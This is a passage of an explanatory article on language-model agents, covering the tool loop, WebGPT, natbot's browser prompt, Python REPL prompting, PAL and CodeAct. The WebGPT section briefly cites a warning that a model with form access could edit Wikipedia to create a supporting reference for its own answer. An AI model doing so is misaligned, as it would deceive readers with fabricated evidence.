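# Language models as agents: prompting a model to use a browser or a code interpreter

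## What is a language model agent, and what does its loop consist of?

A language model agent is a computer system that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps. The model produces text, a program around it runs part of that text as commands, and the results go back to the model as more text, from which it produces the next command. The model itself only writes text, but this loop lets the system search the web, follow links, run code and edit files. The programmer Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, writes that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". People also use the word in more ambitious senses, which are disputed, but one can check whether a given system meets Willison's definition.

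### What the model does with a prompt

A language model is a statistical model of text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the model again, repeating this until the continuation is complete. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes the first stage of training as learning to predict the next word of a document from the words before it. Developers then usually train the model further so that it answers questions and follows instructions instead of just continuing the text in the same style. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how probable each continuation is.

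A prompt is the text that someone gives a model to continue. If the prompt asks for a small public library's Sunday opening hours, the model might continue with "10 am to 4 pm". That answer may be right if the hours were in the training text and have not changed since. If not, the model still produces a continuation, without looking anything up. According to *Function calling and tool use*, documentation from the model-hosting company Together AI, a model has no internet connection, shell or file system. The model can write out the address of the library's page or a correct Python program, but neither has any effect until other software opens the address or runs the program.

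A model's context is all the text it can read when it chooses its next output, and the context window is the upper limit on that text, counted in tokens. Anthropic's *Context windows* includes the response itself in the count and compares the window to a working memory, as distinct from the much larger body of text used to train the model. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* gives one million tokens for Claude Opus 5.5 and equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million would be roughly 2,500 pages. But a model has no memory between calls, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) points out, so a program has to put an earlier event into the text again if the next output is to take account of it.

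### The loop

The harness is the program that builds each prompt, carries out the model's commands and returns the results. (Some engineers call the instructions and command descriptions the "scaffold" and keep "harness" for the code that runs the loop. Hugging Face also records a broader usage, in which the harness is everything except the model.) An action is a command in the model's output that the harness carries out. An observation is what the harness returns afterwards, such as the text of a page or an error message. The model may also write a thought, which is text for its own later use that changes nothing outside the context. A trajectory is the whole sequence of thoughts, actions and observations in one attempt at a task.

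The loop takes eight lines of pseudocode. The exemplars in the first line are worked examples that show the model what to do, and many systems omit them.

```
context = instructions + exemplars + task
repeat at most N times:
    output = model(context)
    context = context + output
    if output contains a final answer: return that answer
    action = the command found in output
    observation = run(action)
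    context = context + observation
```

The model appears only in the third line, and the rest is ordinary code. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". It outputs a request, which the developer's software (or Anthropic's servers, for some commands) carries out.

The harness can find the command in the model's output by searching the text for an agreed pattern. Alternatively, the developer can supply a formal description of each command and its arguments, and the model service then returns any request as a separate structured object, known as a tool call. Anthropic recommends tool calls and regards hand-written code for extracting decisions from prose as a sign that the developer should have used them. The loop can end for reasons other than a finished answer. In Anthropic's version, the harness continues only while the model service reports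 that the model stopped to make a tool call, so the loop also ends if the output reaches its maximum length or the model refuses. The cap of N repetitions is there because a model might never write a final answer.

In the plain-text version, a model that has just written an action in a familiar format is quite likely to write an observation too, because an observation comes next in such text. That observation would be an invented web page, so the harness has to cut off the output at the end of the action and insert the real observation.

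### The same loop in notation

Researchers usually write the loop in the notation of reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from rewards. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, which presents a way of prompting a model to mix thoughts with actions, set it out as follows. At step t the agent receives an observation oₜ and takes an action aₜ according to a policy π(aₜ | cₜ), which gives the probability of each possible action in view of the context

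cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ).

We can write o₁ for the first prompt, which contains the task. After the model takes action aₜ, the harness adds the action and the resulting observation oₜ₊₁ to the context, so that cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁). The model then produces its next action from this new context.

In a language model agent the policy is not a separate component. An action is a string of tokens w₁, …, wₖ, and its probability is the product of the next-token probabilities that the model computes anyway:

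π(aₜ | cₜ) = p(w₁ | cₜ; θ) × p(w₂ | cₜ, w₁; θ) × … × p(wₖ | cₜ, w₁, …, wₖ₋₁; θ).

The weights, θ, have no index t because nothing in the loop changes them. If an agent tries a different command at step 5 after an error at step 4, this is either because c₅ now includes the error message or because of chance in sampling tokens. If the message is removed from the context, it no longer affects the probabilities. The harness also affects behaviour through the context, since it composes much of cₜ. For example, the names of the commands, or the point at which the harness truncates a long page, can change which action the model outputs.

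To include thoughts, Yao and colleagues enlarge the set of possible actions A to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all strings of language. A thought doesn't affect the outside world or return an observation. It is only added to the context, so it can matter only by changing the probabilities of the tokens that come after it.

### One task in three turns

An invented example shows who writes what. The user wants to know when Ashby Road Library opens on Sundays.

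| Turn | Written by | Kind of text | Text added to the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Harness | Prompt | Date: 7 October. Commands: search(words), click(link), finish(answer). Task: find the Sunday opening hours of Ashby Road Library. |
| 1 | Model | Thought | The library's own page should list the hours. |
| 1 | Model | Action | search(Ashby Road Library opening hours) |
| 1 | Harness | Observation | Links: "Ashby Road Library, town council"; "Ashby Road, street map". |
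| 2 | Model | Action | click(Ashby Road Library, town council) |
| 2 | Harness | Observation | Monday to Saturday 9 am to 6 pm. Sunday 1 pm to 5 pm, October to April only. |
| 3 | Model | Thought | It is October, so the library opens on Sundays. |
| 3 | Model | Action | finish(1 pm to 5 pm) |

The harness calls the model three times, each time with everything above that point in the table. The user wrote the task and the town council wrote the opening hours, but the model receives both only as text that the harness has copied in. The harness also supplies the date, without which the model's last thought would have been a guess. If the user asks again the next day in a new session, the agent starts from the first row, because the weights store nothing from the earlier search.

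A commercial system differs mostly in how much text the prompt contains. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The prompt starts with general instructions, definitions of the available commands, the permissions under which shell commands run, and the working directory. The user's request follows. In Bolin's example, the user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model outputs some reasoning and a command to print the file. The harness runs the command, appends the file's contents to the prompt, and calls the model again, so each prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one.

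This way of working gradually fills the context window. If the first prompt has P tokens and each turn adds k more, the model receives P + (t − 1)k tokens at turn t, and TP + kT(T − 1)/2 tokens over T turns. With P = 5,000 and k = 2,000, a window of 200,000 tokens is full after a little under a hundred turns. By then, the model has received nearly ten million tokens, almost all of them repeats. Bolin acknowledges that the amount of data Codex sends grows quadratically. To reduce computation, Codex reuses earlier work on the unchanged beginning of the prompt, and when the conversation gets too long, it replaces the history with a shorter version.

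### What a browser and an interpreter offer

An agent acts on an environment, which Hugging Face defines as an object with a state that takes an action, updates the state and returns an observation. The observation differs from the state. For example, a command that creates a file changes the disk, but the agent may get back only a line of text, or nothing.

In a browser, the state consists of the current page, the browsing history, the contents of any forms and whether the user is logged in. The few actions are clicking, typing, scrolling and going back. Yao's dissertation *Language Agents* (2024) uses a simulated shop called WebShop, in which an agent can search, click on a product, choose an option such as a colour, look at the details, go back and buy. The harness may return an observation as the page's text, a screenshot or the accessibility tree, which is an outline of headings, links,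 buttons and fields that browsers produce for screen readers. A browser gives the agent access to material that other people wrote and keep up to date. It also lets the agent do things that the user may not be able to undo, such as placing an order.

Some environments for reading the web are much smaller than that. Yao and colleagues gave their agent an interface to Wikipedia with three commands. One returned the first five sentences of an article, one found the next sentence that contained a given string, as Ctrl+F does, and one submitted the answer.

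A read-eval-print loop, or REPL, is an interactive interpreter that reads a command, runs it, prints the result and waits for the next. The Python prompt and a command shell are both examples. Its state consists of the variables and files left by earlier commands, and its observations are printed output and error messages. The agent's possible actions are any commands the programming language allows. An agent at a Python prompt can define a function in one turn and use it three turns later, and when a line fails, the interpreter usually reports where and why. An interpreter alone has access only to what is on the machine, so the agent would need a network connection and code that fetches the page to reach the library's website.

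Throughout this loop, the model only receives and produces text. Mialon, Dessì and colleagues (2023) remark in *Augmented Language Models* that there is seemingly no difference between a model writing Python to solve a mathematical problem and writing it to move a robotic arm. The harness or the environment therefore has to provide any barrier between harmless and consequential commands, unless the model happens to write something cautious.

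### Pipeline or loop

A program could also answer the library question without letting the model choose the steps. It would call the model once to turn the question into search words, run the search, open the first result, and call the model again to extract the Sunday hours from the page. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* uses "workflow" for systems like this, in which models and tools follow code paths written in advance, and reserves "agent" for systems in which the model directs the process.

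The pipeline always makes two calls in the same order. If the first search result is the street map, the second call receives the street map and the program cannot go back. In the loop, the model receives the street map as an observation and can then output a click on the other link. However, nobody knows in advance how many calls the loop will make or what they will do. Anthropic therefore recommends pipelines for well-defined tasks, where they are more predictable, and agents for open-ended tasks whose steps the programmer cannot foresee. It also warns that agents cost more and that their errors can compound. This advice is based on work with customers, not on a controlled comparison, but it follows fairly directly from how the two designs work.

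The boundary between workflows and agents is not entirely sharp. In what Anthropic calls routing, the model sorts a customer's message into one of several categories, and this decides only which branch the program follows. In another of its patterns, one call drafts a text and a second criticises it, repeatedly. This is a loop, but the programmer has fixed what happens in every round. To be an agent in Anthropic's sense, a system must not only repeat steps but also let the model's output determine which operation comes next.

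### Prompted and trained agents

A prompt can make a model write search commands instead of an essay. Mialon and colleagues distinguish zero-shot prompting, which gives the model the task without examples, from few-shot prompting, which adds a few worked examples. For an agent, each example is typically a complete trajectory. Yao and colleagues wrote six trajectories for one set of questions and three for another, each with thoughts, actions and observations, and used them to prompt Google's PaLM-540B without changing its weights. A prompted agent in this sense is a model that runs in a loop but has not been trained on that loop or on tasks of that kind.

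The other way is to change the weights beforehand. Developers can train the model on demonstrations, or they can run it through many attempts in a harness, score each attempt (for example, by whether a program passes its tests) and adjust the weights to favour what scored well. Once deployed, the trained agent runs in the same eight lines of pseudocode as a prompted one, and its weights also stay fixed during a task, but it starts with a different value of θ.

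A trained agent is easy to mistake for a prompted one. A developer who writes a page of instructions and connects a model to a shell has only prompted it, but the supplier may already have trained it to act as an agent. Anthropic states that it has optimised Claude on thousands of successful trajectories that use its own published command formats, including those for a shell, a file editor and a browser, and that Claude therefore uses these more reliably than a developer's own equivalents. Almost every current model has also had further training in following instructions. That does not by itself make a model a trained agent if the training involved no acting in loops, but an outsider often cannot tell whether it did. A model pretrained on recent web text has probably also been trained on published agent transcripts. The clear cases of prompting alone are mostly older models, from before suppliers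 began to train for this use.

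## How can a prompt alone make a model operate a browser?

In December 2021 OpenAI published WebGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that answers questions by searching the web through a text browser. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (*WebGPT*, 2021) trained GPT-3 on thousands of examples of people using that browser, because they thought a model trained only on ordinary text would not know how to write the browser's commands. Nine months later a small program called natbot put the commands in the prompt instead, and GPT-3 operated a real browser with no further training.

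### WebGPT's text browser

Most of WebGPT's questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The harness sends the model's search queries to Microsoft's Bing and reduces each page to text. It shows each link as a number followed by the link's text and, if the link leads to another site, that site's domain. The model receives one part of the page at a time and must reply with a command from a fixed list.

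| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Search, with a query | Shows a page of Bing results |
| Clicked on link, with a link's number | Opens that link |
| Find in page, with some text | Moves to the next place where the text occurs |
| Quote, with some text | Saves the passage as a reference, if it is on the page |
| Scrolled down or Scrolled up, with 1, 2 or 3 | Moves through the page |
| Top | Returns to the top of the page |
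| Back | Returns to the previous page |
| End: Answer | Stops browsing and starts the answer |
| End: Nonsense, Controversial | Stops without an answer |

The harness treats any other text as an invalid action, which it ignores but still counts towards the limit (100 actions in the main evaluation). For example, "click link 3" would be invalid because some of the commands, including the one for clicking, are in the past tense.

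At each step, WebGPT's harness starts a fresh context containing the question, the visible part of the page and a written summary of past actions. In Codex, by contrast, the context grows with every turn. WebGPT's model has to use the Quote command to save a passage for the answer. When browsing ends, the harness gives the model the question and the saved quotations, and the model writes its answer from them.

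WebGPT could not fill in forms and could affect the outside world only by sending queries to Bing and following existing links. Nakano and colleagues warned that a model with access to forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer.

### What the training added

Nakano and colleagues thought GPT-3 could already understand a passage and combine material into an answer. They said it needed demonstrations because a model trained only on natural language "does not know the format of valid commands". They state this as a premise, without reporting an experiment to support it.

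Fifty-six paid contractors produced the data. They made 6,209 demonstrations, in which a person researched a question in a graphical version of the browser, and 21,548 comparisons, in which a person chose the better of two answers written by models. A demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10, so the work took roughly 5,000 hours in total.

OpenAI used the demonstrations for behaviour cloning, which trains the model to output the command the person issued at the same point. It used the comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer people will prefer. In the best system, the largest cloned model, with 175 billion weights, produced 64 answers to each question, and the reward model picked one. OpenAI also tried reinforcement learning against the reward model, but it added little when the reward model was already choosing among 64 answers.

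People preferred WebGPT's answers to the demonstrators' own answers 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time, with ties counting as half. The comparison with the demonstrators is more informative because both sides gave references and worked to similar criteria. For the Reddit comparison, the researchers removed the references from WebGPT's answers and hired new judges, but the answers still differed in style, and the people on Reddit had not been writing to OpenAI's instructions. On TruthfulQA, a set of short questions that invite common misconceptions, WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time and both true and informative 54% of the time. WebGPT did better than GPT-3 without a browser but worse than people.

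Behaviour cloning alone would probably not have matched the demonstrators. Judges preferred the best-of-64 system to the demonstrators 56% of the time and to the plain cloned model 68% of the time. If preferences combine as they do in the Elo ratings used in chess, which Nakano and colleagues adopt for their reward model, we can divide odds of 56 to 44 by odds of 68 to 32. This gives odds of about 0.6, so the cloned model would win about 37% of comparisons with the demonstrators. The estimate is rough because it joins two separate sets of comparisons, but it suggests that much of WebGPT's quality came from using a model of human preferences to choose among many attempts.

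### An earlier attempt to buy AirPods

Before OpenAI published WebGPT, the developer Sharif Shameem had already run GPT-3 in a browser without training it. On 17 June 2021, posting as sharifshameem (2021), he showed GPT-3 controlling Chrome with the objective "please buy me Airpods". It reached the product page on Walmart's site but then got sidetracked by the privacy policy. When someone asked about training, Shameem replied, "No fine tuning, just few shot prompting".

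Each of Shameem's prompts contained the objective, the possible actions and part of a simplified version of the page's DOM (document object model), the tree of elements that a browser builds from a page's code. Even the simplified DOM was much too large for one prompt, so Shameem split it into chunks and gave each to a separate call of the model. Each call proposed an action, and a further prompt chose among the proposals, somewhat like a tournament. He claimed that the time per action grows only with the logarithm of the page's size. That is possible if the calls in each round run at the same time, but the number of calls, and so the cost, still grows in proportion to the page's size.

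This design may help to explain the privacy policy. When a call includes only the bottom of a page, the model has to propose something from there, and then has to reject it when given the selecting prompt. But Shameem does not give a cause, and he showed only one attempt. That attempt does show that GPT-3, given a few examples, could write commands that a harness could carry out. It also shows that Nakano and colleagues' premise is limited. A model cannot guess the format of unfamiliar commands, but a developer can include that format in the prompt.

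### How natbot turns a page into a numbered list

Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, posted a demonstration of natbot on 29 September 2022 (natfriedman, 2022). He had been experimenting with GPT-3 and a browser for "the last couple days", and he credited Shameem and Adept, a company building agents of this kind. He promised to publish the code shortly, and the software index Ecosyste.ms dates the repository to four minutes after the post. The next day, Willison (2022) linked to the repository in *nat/natbot*, called it an "extremely devious hack" and recommended the prompt as "fascinating".

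According to Friedman, the hardest part was getting the DOM out of Chrome and converting it into a form that GPT-3 could read in a single prompt, not writing the prompt itself. A programmer he found on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, helped him write the converter. OpenAI had also hired people on Upwork for WebGPT, but to demonstrate browsing and judge answers.

LangChain, a library for building software on top of language models, later included a version of natbot, and its code shows how the conversion works. The program opens a visible browser window and takes a snapshot of the page's elements with their positions. It discards scripts, styling and everything outside the visible part of the page. It then reduces the remaining elements to a few types, namely links, buttons, input fields, images and plain text, and numbers them in order. The format treats a link and the words inside it as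 one element. Suppose that a library's page contains this code:

```
<div class="nav-item"><a href="/hours" class="btn-2"><span>Opening hours</span></a></div>
<button type="submit" class="go"><i class="icon"></i>Search</button>
```

In natbot's format the model would receive:

```
<link id=0>Opening hours</link>
<button id=1>Search</button>
```

The numbers let the model refer to an element without describing it or knowing where it is. The harness keeps a table of each element's position, so if the model outputs `CLICK 0`, the harness looks up element 0 and clicks at its centre. Choosing a number from a list is much closer to writing ordinary text than moving a pointer is.

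The conversion also loses information. It drops the link's address, `/hours`, so the model has to judge a link by its words, whereas WebGPT's format gave the domain of links to other sites. It omits buttons that have an icon but no text label, so the model can't press them. Someone who had built a similar program replied to Friedman that simplifying the page removes cues a model could use, such as the names web designers give to classes of elements.

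Errors can also go unreported. If the model outputs a number that is not in the table, LangChain's program prints "Could not find element" on the user's screen but does not add the message to the next prompt. The program also keeps old table entries when a click leads to a new page, so a number left over from a longer page makes it click where the old element was, and something else may be there now.

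### The prompt

A copy of LangChain's version on Hugging Face contains the full prompt. It first lists what the model will receive: an objective, the address of the current page and a simplified description of what is visible. Then it defines five commands:

- `SCROLL UP` moves up one page.
- `SCROLL DOWN` moves down one page.
- `CLICK X` clicks on element X.
- `TYPE X "TEXT"` types the text into field X.
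- `TYPESUBMIT X "TEXT"` types the text into field X and presses Enter.

After explaining the numbered elements, the prompt gives advice on strategy. The model always starts on Google and should submit a query that will lead to the best page for its objective. If it is on Google with no results yet, it should probably use `TYPESUBMIT`. If its previous command was a `TYPESUBMIT`, the next should probably be a `CLICK`. It should not try to use elements it cannot see.

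Three examples follow. In the first, the model starts on Google's home page, and the objective is to find a two-bedroom house for sale in Anchorage, Alaska, for under $750,000. The correct command is `TYPESUBMIT 8 "anchorage redfin"` (Redfin is a property site). The second also starts on Google, but the objective is to reserve a table for four at Dorsia at 8 pm, and the command is `TYPESUBMIT 8 "dorsia nyc opentable"`. In the third, the model has nearly the same objective but is already on OpenTable, a restaurant-booking site, and it enters the restaurant's name in field 12. Dorsia is the fictional restaurant in *American Psycho*, so Friedman probably wrote these examples by hand rather than taking them from successful runs.

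Each of the three exemplars covers a single turn and uses the `TYPESUBMIT` command. The model therefore gets no example of a click, a scroll or a complete task, and has to rely on the written descriptions of the other four commands. The exemplars do show that the element number has to come from the page. The advice gives `TYPESUBMIT 7` as an example, but on the Google page in the exemplars, element 7 is the logo and the search box is element 8.

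The prompt ends with four slots, which the harness fills in at each turn: the list of elements, the objective, the address and the previous command. In the notation of the previous section, the context is

cₜ = (instructions, exemplars, objective, oₜ, aₜ₋₁),

where oₜ is the current page with its address and aₜ₋₁ is the last command. Earlier pages and commands are gone, which becomes costly when a task requires the agent to combine what it has found on several pages. The page itself has to fit as well. LangChain cuts the list at 4,500 characters, enough for perhaps a hundred short elements, and the address at 100. It suggests limiting the model's output to 50 tokens, which is plenty for a command but leaves little room for writing out a thought first.

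The command list has no equivalent of WebGPT's "Back", "Quote" or "End". A model that opens the wrong page has to find a link out of it, and it cannot signal that it has finished. For the Anchorage objective, the most the model can do is leave suitable houses displayed in the browser window, where a person has to notice them.

### A house in Anchorage, turn by turn

The table continues the Anchorage objective past the single turn in the prompt. Everything from turn 2 on is invented, including the numbers and labels on Redfin's page.

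| Turn | Relevant elements on the page | Previous command | Model's command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (from the prompt) | Google: input 8, "Search" | None | `TYPESUBMIT 8 "anchorage redfin"` |
| 2 (invented) | Google results: link 19, "Anchorage homes for sale, Redfin" | `TYPESUBMIT 8 "anchorage redfin"` | `CLICK 19` |
| 3 (invented) | Redfin: button 6, "Price"; button 7, "Beds" | `CLICK 19` | `CLICK 6` |
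| 4 (invented) | Price panel: input 11, "Maximum"; button 12, "Done" | `CLICK 6` | `TYPE 11 "750000"` |
| 5 (invented) | Price panel: input 11, now containing 750000; button 12, "Done" | `TYPE 11 "750000"` | `CLICK 12` |
| 6 (invented) | Redfin: button 6, "Up to $750k"; button 7, "Beds" | `CLICK 12` | `CLICK 7` |

Much of the success of the first two turns would be due to what Friedman wrote in the prompt. The user did not mention Redfin, but both of the exemplars on Google add the name of a suitable website to the query. In effect, they search for a site that can do the task before looking for the answer. The model could copy its first command from the exemplar for this exact objective, but for a new one, such as finding a cheap flight, it would have to think of a travel site to add, as the exemplars do with Redfin and OpenTable. The advice to click after a search accounts for turn 2.

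From turn 3 on, the prompt offers very little help. It doesn't explain that "under $750k" relates to a button labelled "Price", or that a panel needs to be closed with "Done". If the model gets these right, it is using what it learned about websites and English in its original training.

Turn 6 depends on how Redfin labels its buttons. The only earlier command in the prompt is `CLICK 12`, so the model can tell that the price is already set only from button 6's new label, "Up to $750k". If the button were still labeled "Price", the model might well reopen the panel and retype the amount. LangChain's program types without first clearing the field, so the maximum could become 750000750000.

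### How well natbot worked

Friedman called the result "quite flakey" and "just a toy". He had not done much work on the prompt and thought there was a lot of room for improvement. Neither his thread nor the *natbot* README gives a success rate. The README lists desired improvements, including a better prompt, a better conversion of the page, the use of several tabs, and a recorder to collect human feedback for better examples. One person who tried the program reported that Walmart's site blocked it as a bot after about five seconds.

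The maker of BrowseGPT, a similar browser extension that also used GPT-3, was equally frank in its Chrome Web Store listing, calling it "Sort of" useful and explaining that it sometimes gets stuck in a loop, clicks on the wrong thing or goes to an address that does not exist. Such programs probably failed often, but we cannot calculate a failure rate from these accounts.

Later work supports Friedman's view of where the difficulty lay. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) describes a browsing tool based on natbot, with a crawler that reads pages, an interface that translates commands, and a loop that builds the prompts. During the experiments, the researchers changed the crawler a great deal but barely changed the interface or the loop. They improved the tool on four tasks, including buying something on Amazon and logging in to Gmail, so it may have performed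 worse on other sites. They were confident that a better browsing setup was possible.

Newer systems still use a numbered list of page elements, but they usually give the model more history. The prompt in *WebSynthesis* (2025) has commands such as `click [id]` and `type [id] [content]`, and it includes the earlier observations, thoughts and actions, while the only history in natbot's prompt was the last command. Glama's *system prompt*, a copy of the instructions for the open-source agent browser-use, also identifies each element by a number, a type and its text.

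### What came from the prompt and what came from training

Natbot and Shameem's program show that a model can learn a command format from its prompt. In the same month as natbot, programmers used prompts in much the same way to make a model use a Python interpreter. However, by 2022 the name GPT-3 also covered versions that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, and Friedman's thread does not specify which version he used. That training could have made the model better at obeying a list of commands, though it would not by itself make natbot a trained agent.

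WebGPT's results suggest that its demonstrations did much more than teach the format. A model should be able to learn nine or ten commands from a few examples, so if the demonstrations taught only the format, adding more would soon stop helping. But each doubling of the number of demonstrations kept raising the reward model's score by about 0.13. On Nakano and colleagues' scale, this means judges would prefer the answers of the model trained on twice as many demonstrations about 53% of the time. Choosing among 64 answers produced a larger gain, which cannot have come from learning the format because the cloned model already knew the commands.

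It is harder to say how much worse a prompted GPT-3 would have done at WebGPT's task. WebGPT answered questions and people judged its answers, whereas natbot attempted errands and has no published score. Nakano and colleagues compared their trained models with one another, with people and with GPT-3 without a browser. To measure the value of the demonstrations directly, they would also have needed to test a GPT-3 that hadn't been trained on them, using the same browser and questions, with the command list in its prompt.

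## What does a model gain from a read-eval-print loop?

On 10 September 2022, nineteen days before Friedman posted natbot, Riley Goodside published a prompt for GPT-3 under the heading "You are GPT-3, and you can't do math". He described it on Twitter (goodside, 2022) as an instruction to answer calculation questions by consulting a Python REPL. He had no harness, so he pasted GPT-3's code into an interpreter himself, then pasted the result back into the prompt so that GPT-3 could continue. He explained that GPT-3 could also have predicted the result itself, "but it would be wrong".

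When someone replied that they had seen a similar experiment in JavaScript a few months earlier, Goodside agreed that the idea was not new. He thought the only part that might be new was using a zero-shot instruction instead of training the model further. He also warned people to run the code only in a sandbox, because GPT-3 would write a command to delete the hard drive if asked.

Two days later the AI researcher Sergey Karayev replaced the pasting with a program. According to The Decoder's *AI researchers push GPT-3's boundaries with Python*, his prompt made GPT-3 answer each question with a Python statement or a short program, which an interpreter in the cloud then ran. In one example the code fetched current share prices, which could not have been in GPT-3's training data. The interpreter's result went to the user, apparently without passing through GPT-3 again, so GPT-3 could not fix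 code that failed, and the system was closer to a fixed pipeline than to an agent's loop.

### Why the model has to stop at "Out["

On 17 October, Willison (2022), in *You are GPT-3*, recommended Goodside's next version, which covered arithmetic, string operations and Wikipedia lookups. This version used the format of IPython, a Python shell that labels the first command `In [1]` and its value `Out[1]`. Goodside still pasted everything by hand.

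This format makes the model especially likely to invent the observation, the problem described in the first section, because the web contains many sessions in which `Out[1]` follows `In [1]`. Goodside prevented this with a stop sequence, a string that ends the output as soon as the model writes it. With `Out[` as the stop sequence, GPT-3 stopped after writing its command, and Goodside could insert what IPython had actually returned.

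In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) prompted a model to solve school-level word problems by writing short Python programs. The model got 72.0% of the answers right when an interpreter ran the programs, but 23.2% when it had to write the result of its own program without running it.

Stopping at "Out[" misses some cases, because IPython puts that label only on the value of an expression and displays printed text and error messages without it. After a command that only sets a variable, a model could go straight on to `In [2]` without receiving the error message from `In [1]`. More recent prompts usually have the model put its code in a marked block, so that the harness can stop at the end of the block whatever the code does. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) reproduces one such prompt, which asks for exactly one block per turn.

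### One calculation, including a mistake

Suppose that a user wants to know how many people visit Ashby Road Library on an average Sunday, and supplies a file of daily counts for 2025. In this invented session the model writes the commands and IPython supplies the rest. (IPython's real error message is longer, and this is its last line.)

```
In [1]: lines = open("visits.csv").read().splitlines()
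   ...: len(lines), lines[:2]
Out[1]: (365, ['2025-01-01;0', '2025-01-02;874'])

In [2]: from datetime import date
   ...: visits = {}
   ...: for line in lines:
   ...:     day, n = line.split(";")
   ...:     visits[date.fromisoformat(day)] = int(n)
ValueError: invalid literal for int() with base 10: '1,120'

In [3]: for line in lines:
   ...:     day, n = line.split(";")
   ...:     visits[date.fromisoformat(day)] = int(n.replace(",", ""))
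   ...: sundays = [n for d, n in visits.items() if d.weekday() == 6]
   ...: sum(sundays) / len(sundays)
Out[3]: 225.0
```

The most obvious gain is exact computation. Python adds the Sunday counts and divides them correctly, whereas a model working in text would have to predict the digits of the answer.

The session also keeps data outside the context. The variable `lines` holds 365 entries, of which the model has received two, and it is still there two turns later. *EffGen* (2026), a toolkit for building agents from small models, expresses this as S′ = exec(c, N, S). Here c is the code, N is the set of built-in functions that the code may use, and S and S′ are the variables before and after it runs. Only what the interpreter displays goes into the context, so S can be far larger than the context window. (EffGen leaves `open` and `import` out of N for safety, so this session would fail there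 on its first line.)

Error messages can help the model correct its code. The model's second command treated every count as a plain number, and the error message includes the string that caused the failure, '1,120'. With that message in its context, the model is much more likely to write a command that removes commas. But a failed command can leave work half done. The second command had already stored the days before the bad line when it stopped. This is harmless here because the third command overwrites them, but if the code had been adding to a running total, running it again would have counted those days twice.

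Finally, one action can combine many operations. The third command converts 365 lines, picks out the Sundays, adds them up and divides. An agent whose actions each convert a single line would need 365 turns to convert them all.

### How much the interpreter adds

Gao and colleagues ran each program only once, after the model had finished writing, and did not return the result to the model. Their experiments therefore test exact computation and combined operations, but not persistent variables or feedback from errors.

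Each benchmark had a fixed prompt, usually with three to six exemplars. In one exemplar, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each, and the solution consists of lines such as `money_spent = bagels * bagel_cost`. The exemplars leave out the final number, which the interpreter computes. The main comparison was with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the exemplars work through the problem in words and the model does the arithmetic while writing its answer. Both methods used Codex, a model that OpenAI had trained on code (not the later agent of the same name).

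On GSM8K, the set of word problems behind the figures above, Codex solved 65.6% when it reasoned in words and 72.0% when it wrote programs. The researchers then made a harder set, GSM-Hard, by replacing one number in each problem with a random number of up to seven digits. Codex solved 61.2% of these with programs but only 23.1% in words. The researchers compared both versions of 25 problems, and in 16 of them Codex's written reasoning was nearly the same for the small and large numbers. So the main problem was probably the arithmetic rather than errors in choosing the steps.

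The advantage on ordinary problems is smaller when the model makes many attempts at each one. Taking the most common of 40 Codex answers to each GSM8K problem gave 78.0% accuracy with reasoning in words and 80.4% with programs. The advantage also depends on how well the model can write programs. An older model, text-davinci-001, did better when it reasoned in words.

Meaningful variable names help a model write correct programs, even though Python would run the same code with any names. When Gao and colleagues replaced the meaningful names in the exemplars with arbitrary letters, accuracy dropped from 71.8% to 59.0%, below the 63.1% for reasoning in words. The names matter because the model has to keep track of which quantity in the story each line refers to.

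### Code against tool calls

Most agents in 2023 wrote each action as a line of text in an agreed format or as a tool call in JSON, a notation for structured data. In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared both formats with actions written as Python code, an approach they named CodeAct. They wrote 82 tasks in areas such as travel planning, finance and web browsing, and each area had its own set of tools. An agent could call one tool at a time in JSON or text, or use the same tools as functions inside a Python program. The prompts included no worked examples, and agents had at most ten turns per attempt.

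Code had the highest success rate, sometimes in a tie, for 12 of the 17 models. The best model, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, solved 74.4% of the tasks with code, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. It also needed fewer turns with code, averaging 5.5 compared with 7.7 for text and 7.6 for JSON. A travel task shows how the difference can arise. A program can look up every hotel in a loop and keep the cheapest, while an agent that writes JSON has to request each price separately and find the minimum itself.

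In another test, each task needed only one call, so there were no calls to combine. For most models, code still did about as well as the other formats or better, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the amount of code in training data. But the large advantage appeared on the tasks with several steps. The limit of ten turns may have contributed to it, since an agent that uses a turn for every call is more likely to run out of turns.

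Weaker models gained little from writing code. None of the open models solved more than 16% of the tasks in any format, and Anthropic's small Claude Instant did better with JSON (31.7%) than with code (20.7%). Wang and colleagues suspected that some developers had already trained their models to write JSON calls. Developers now train much more heavily for tool calls, so the gap between code and JSON could be quite different for a current model.

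### A long input as a variable

In the library session, the file stayed out of the context because the model happened to display only two lines of it. The harness in *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) keeps everything the user supplies out of the context by design, storing it as a string in a Python REPL. The model first receives only a description of the input, such as its length and how to access parts of it, and then writes code to search it, split it or print pieces. The harness shortens whatever the code prints, so the model can't load the whole input into its context just by printing it. The prompt in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* limits printed output to 20,000 characters per block.

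The REPL also contains a function that calls a language model. Suppose that the input is a list of thousands of questions and the user asks how many of them ask for a place. No keyword search will sort them reliably, but the model can write

```
kinds = [llm_query("Answer person, place or number. What does this ask for? " + q)
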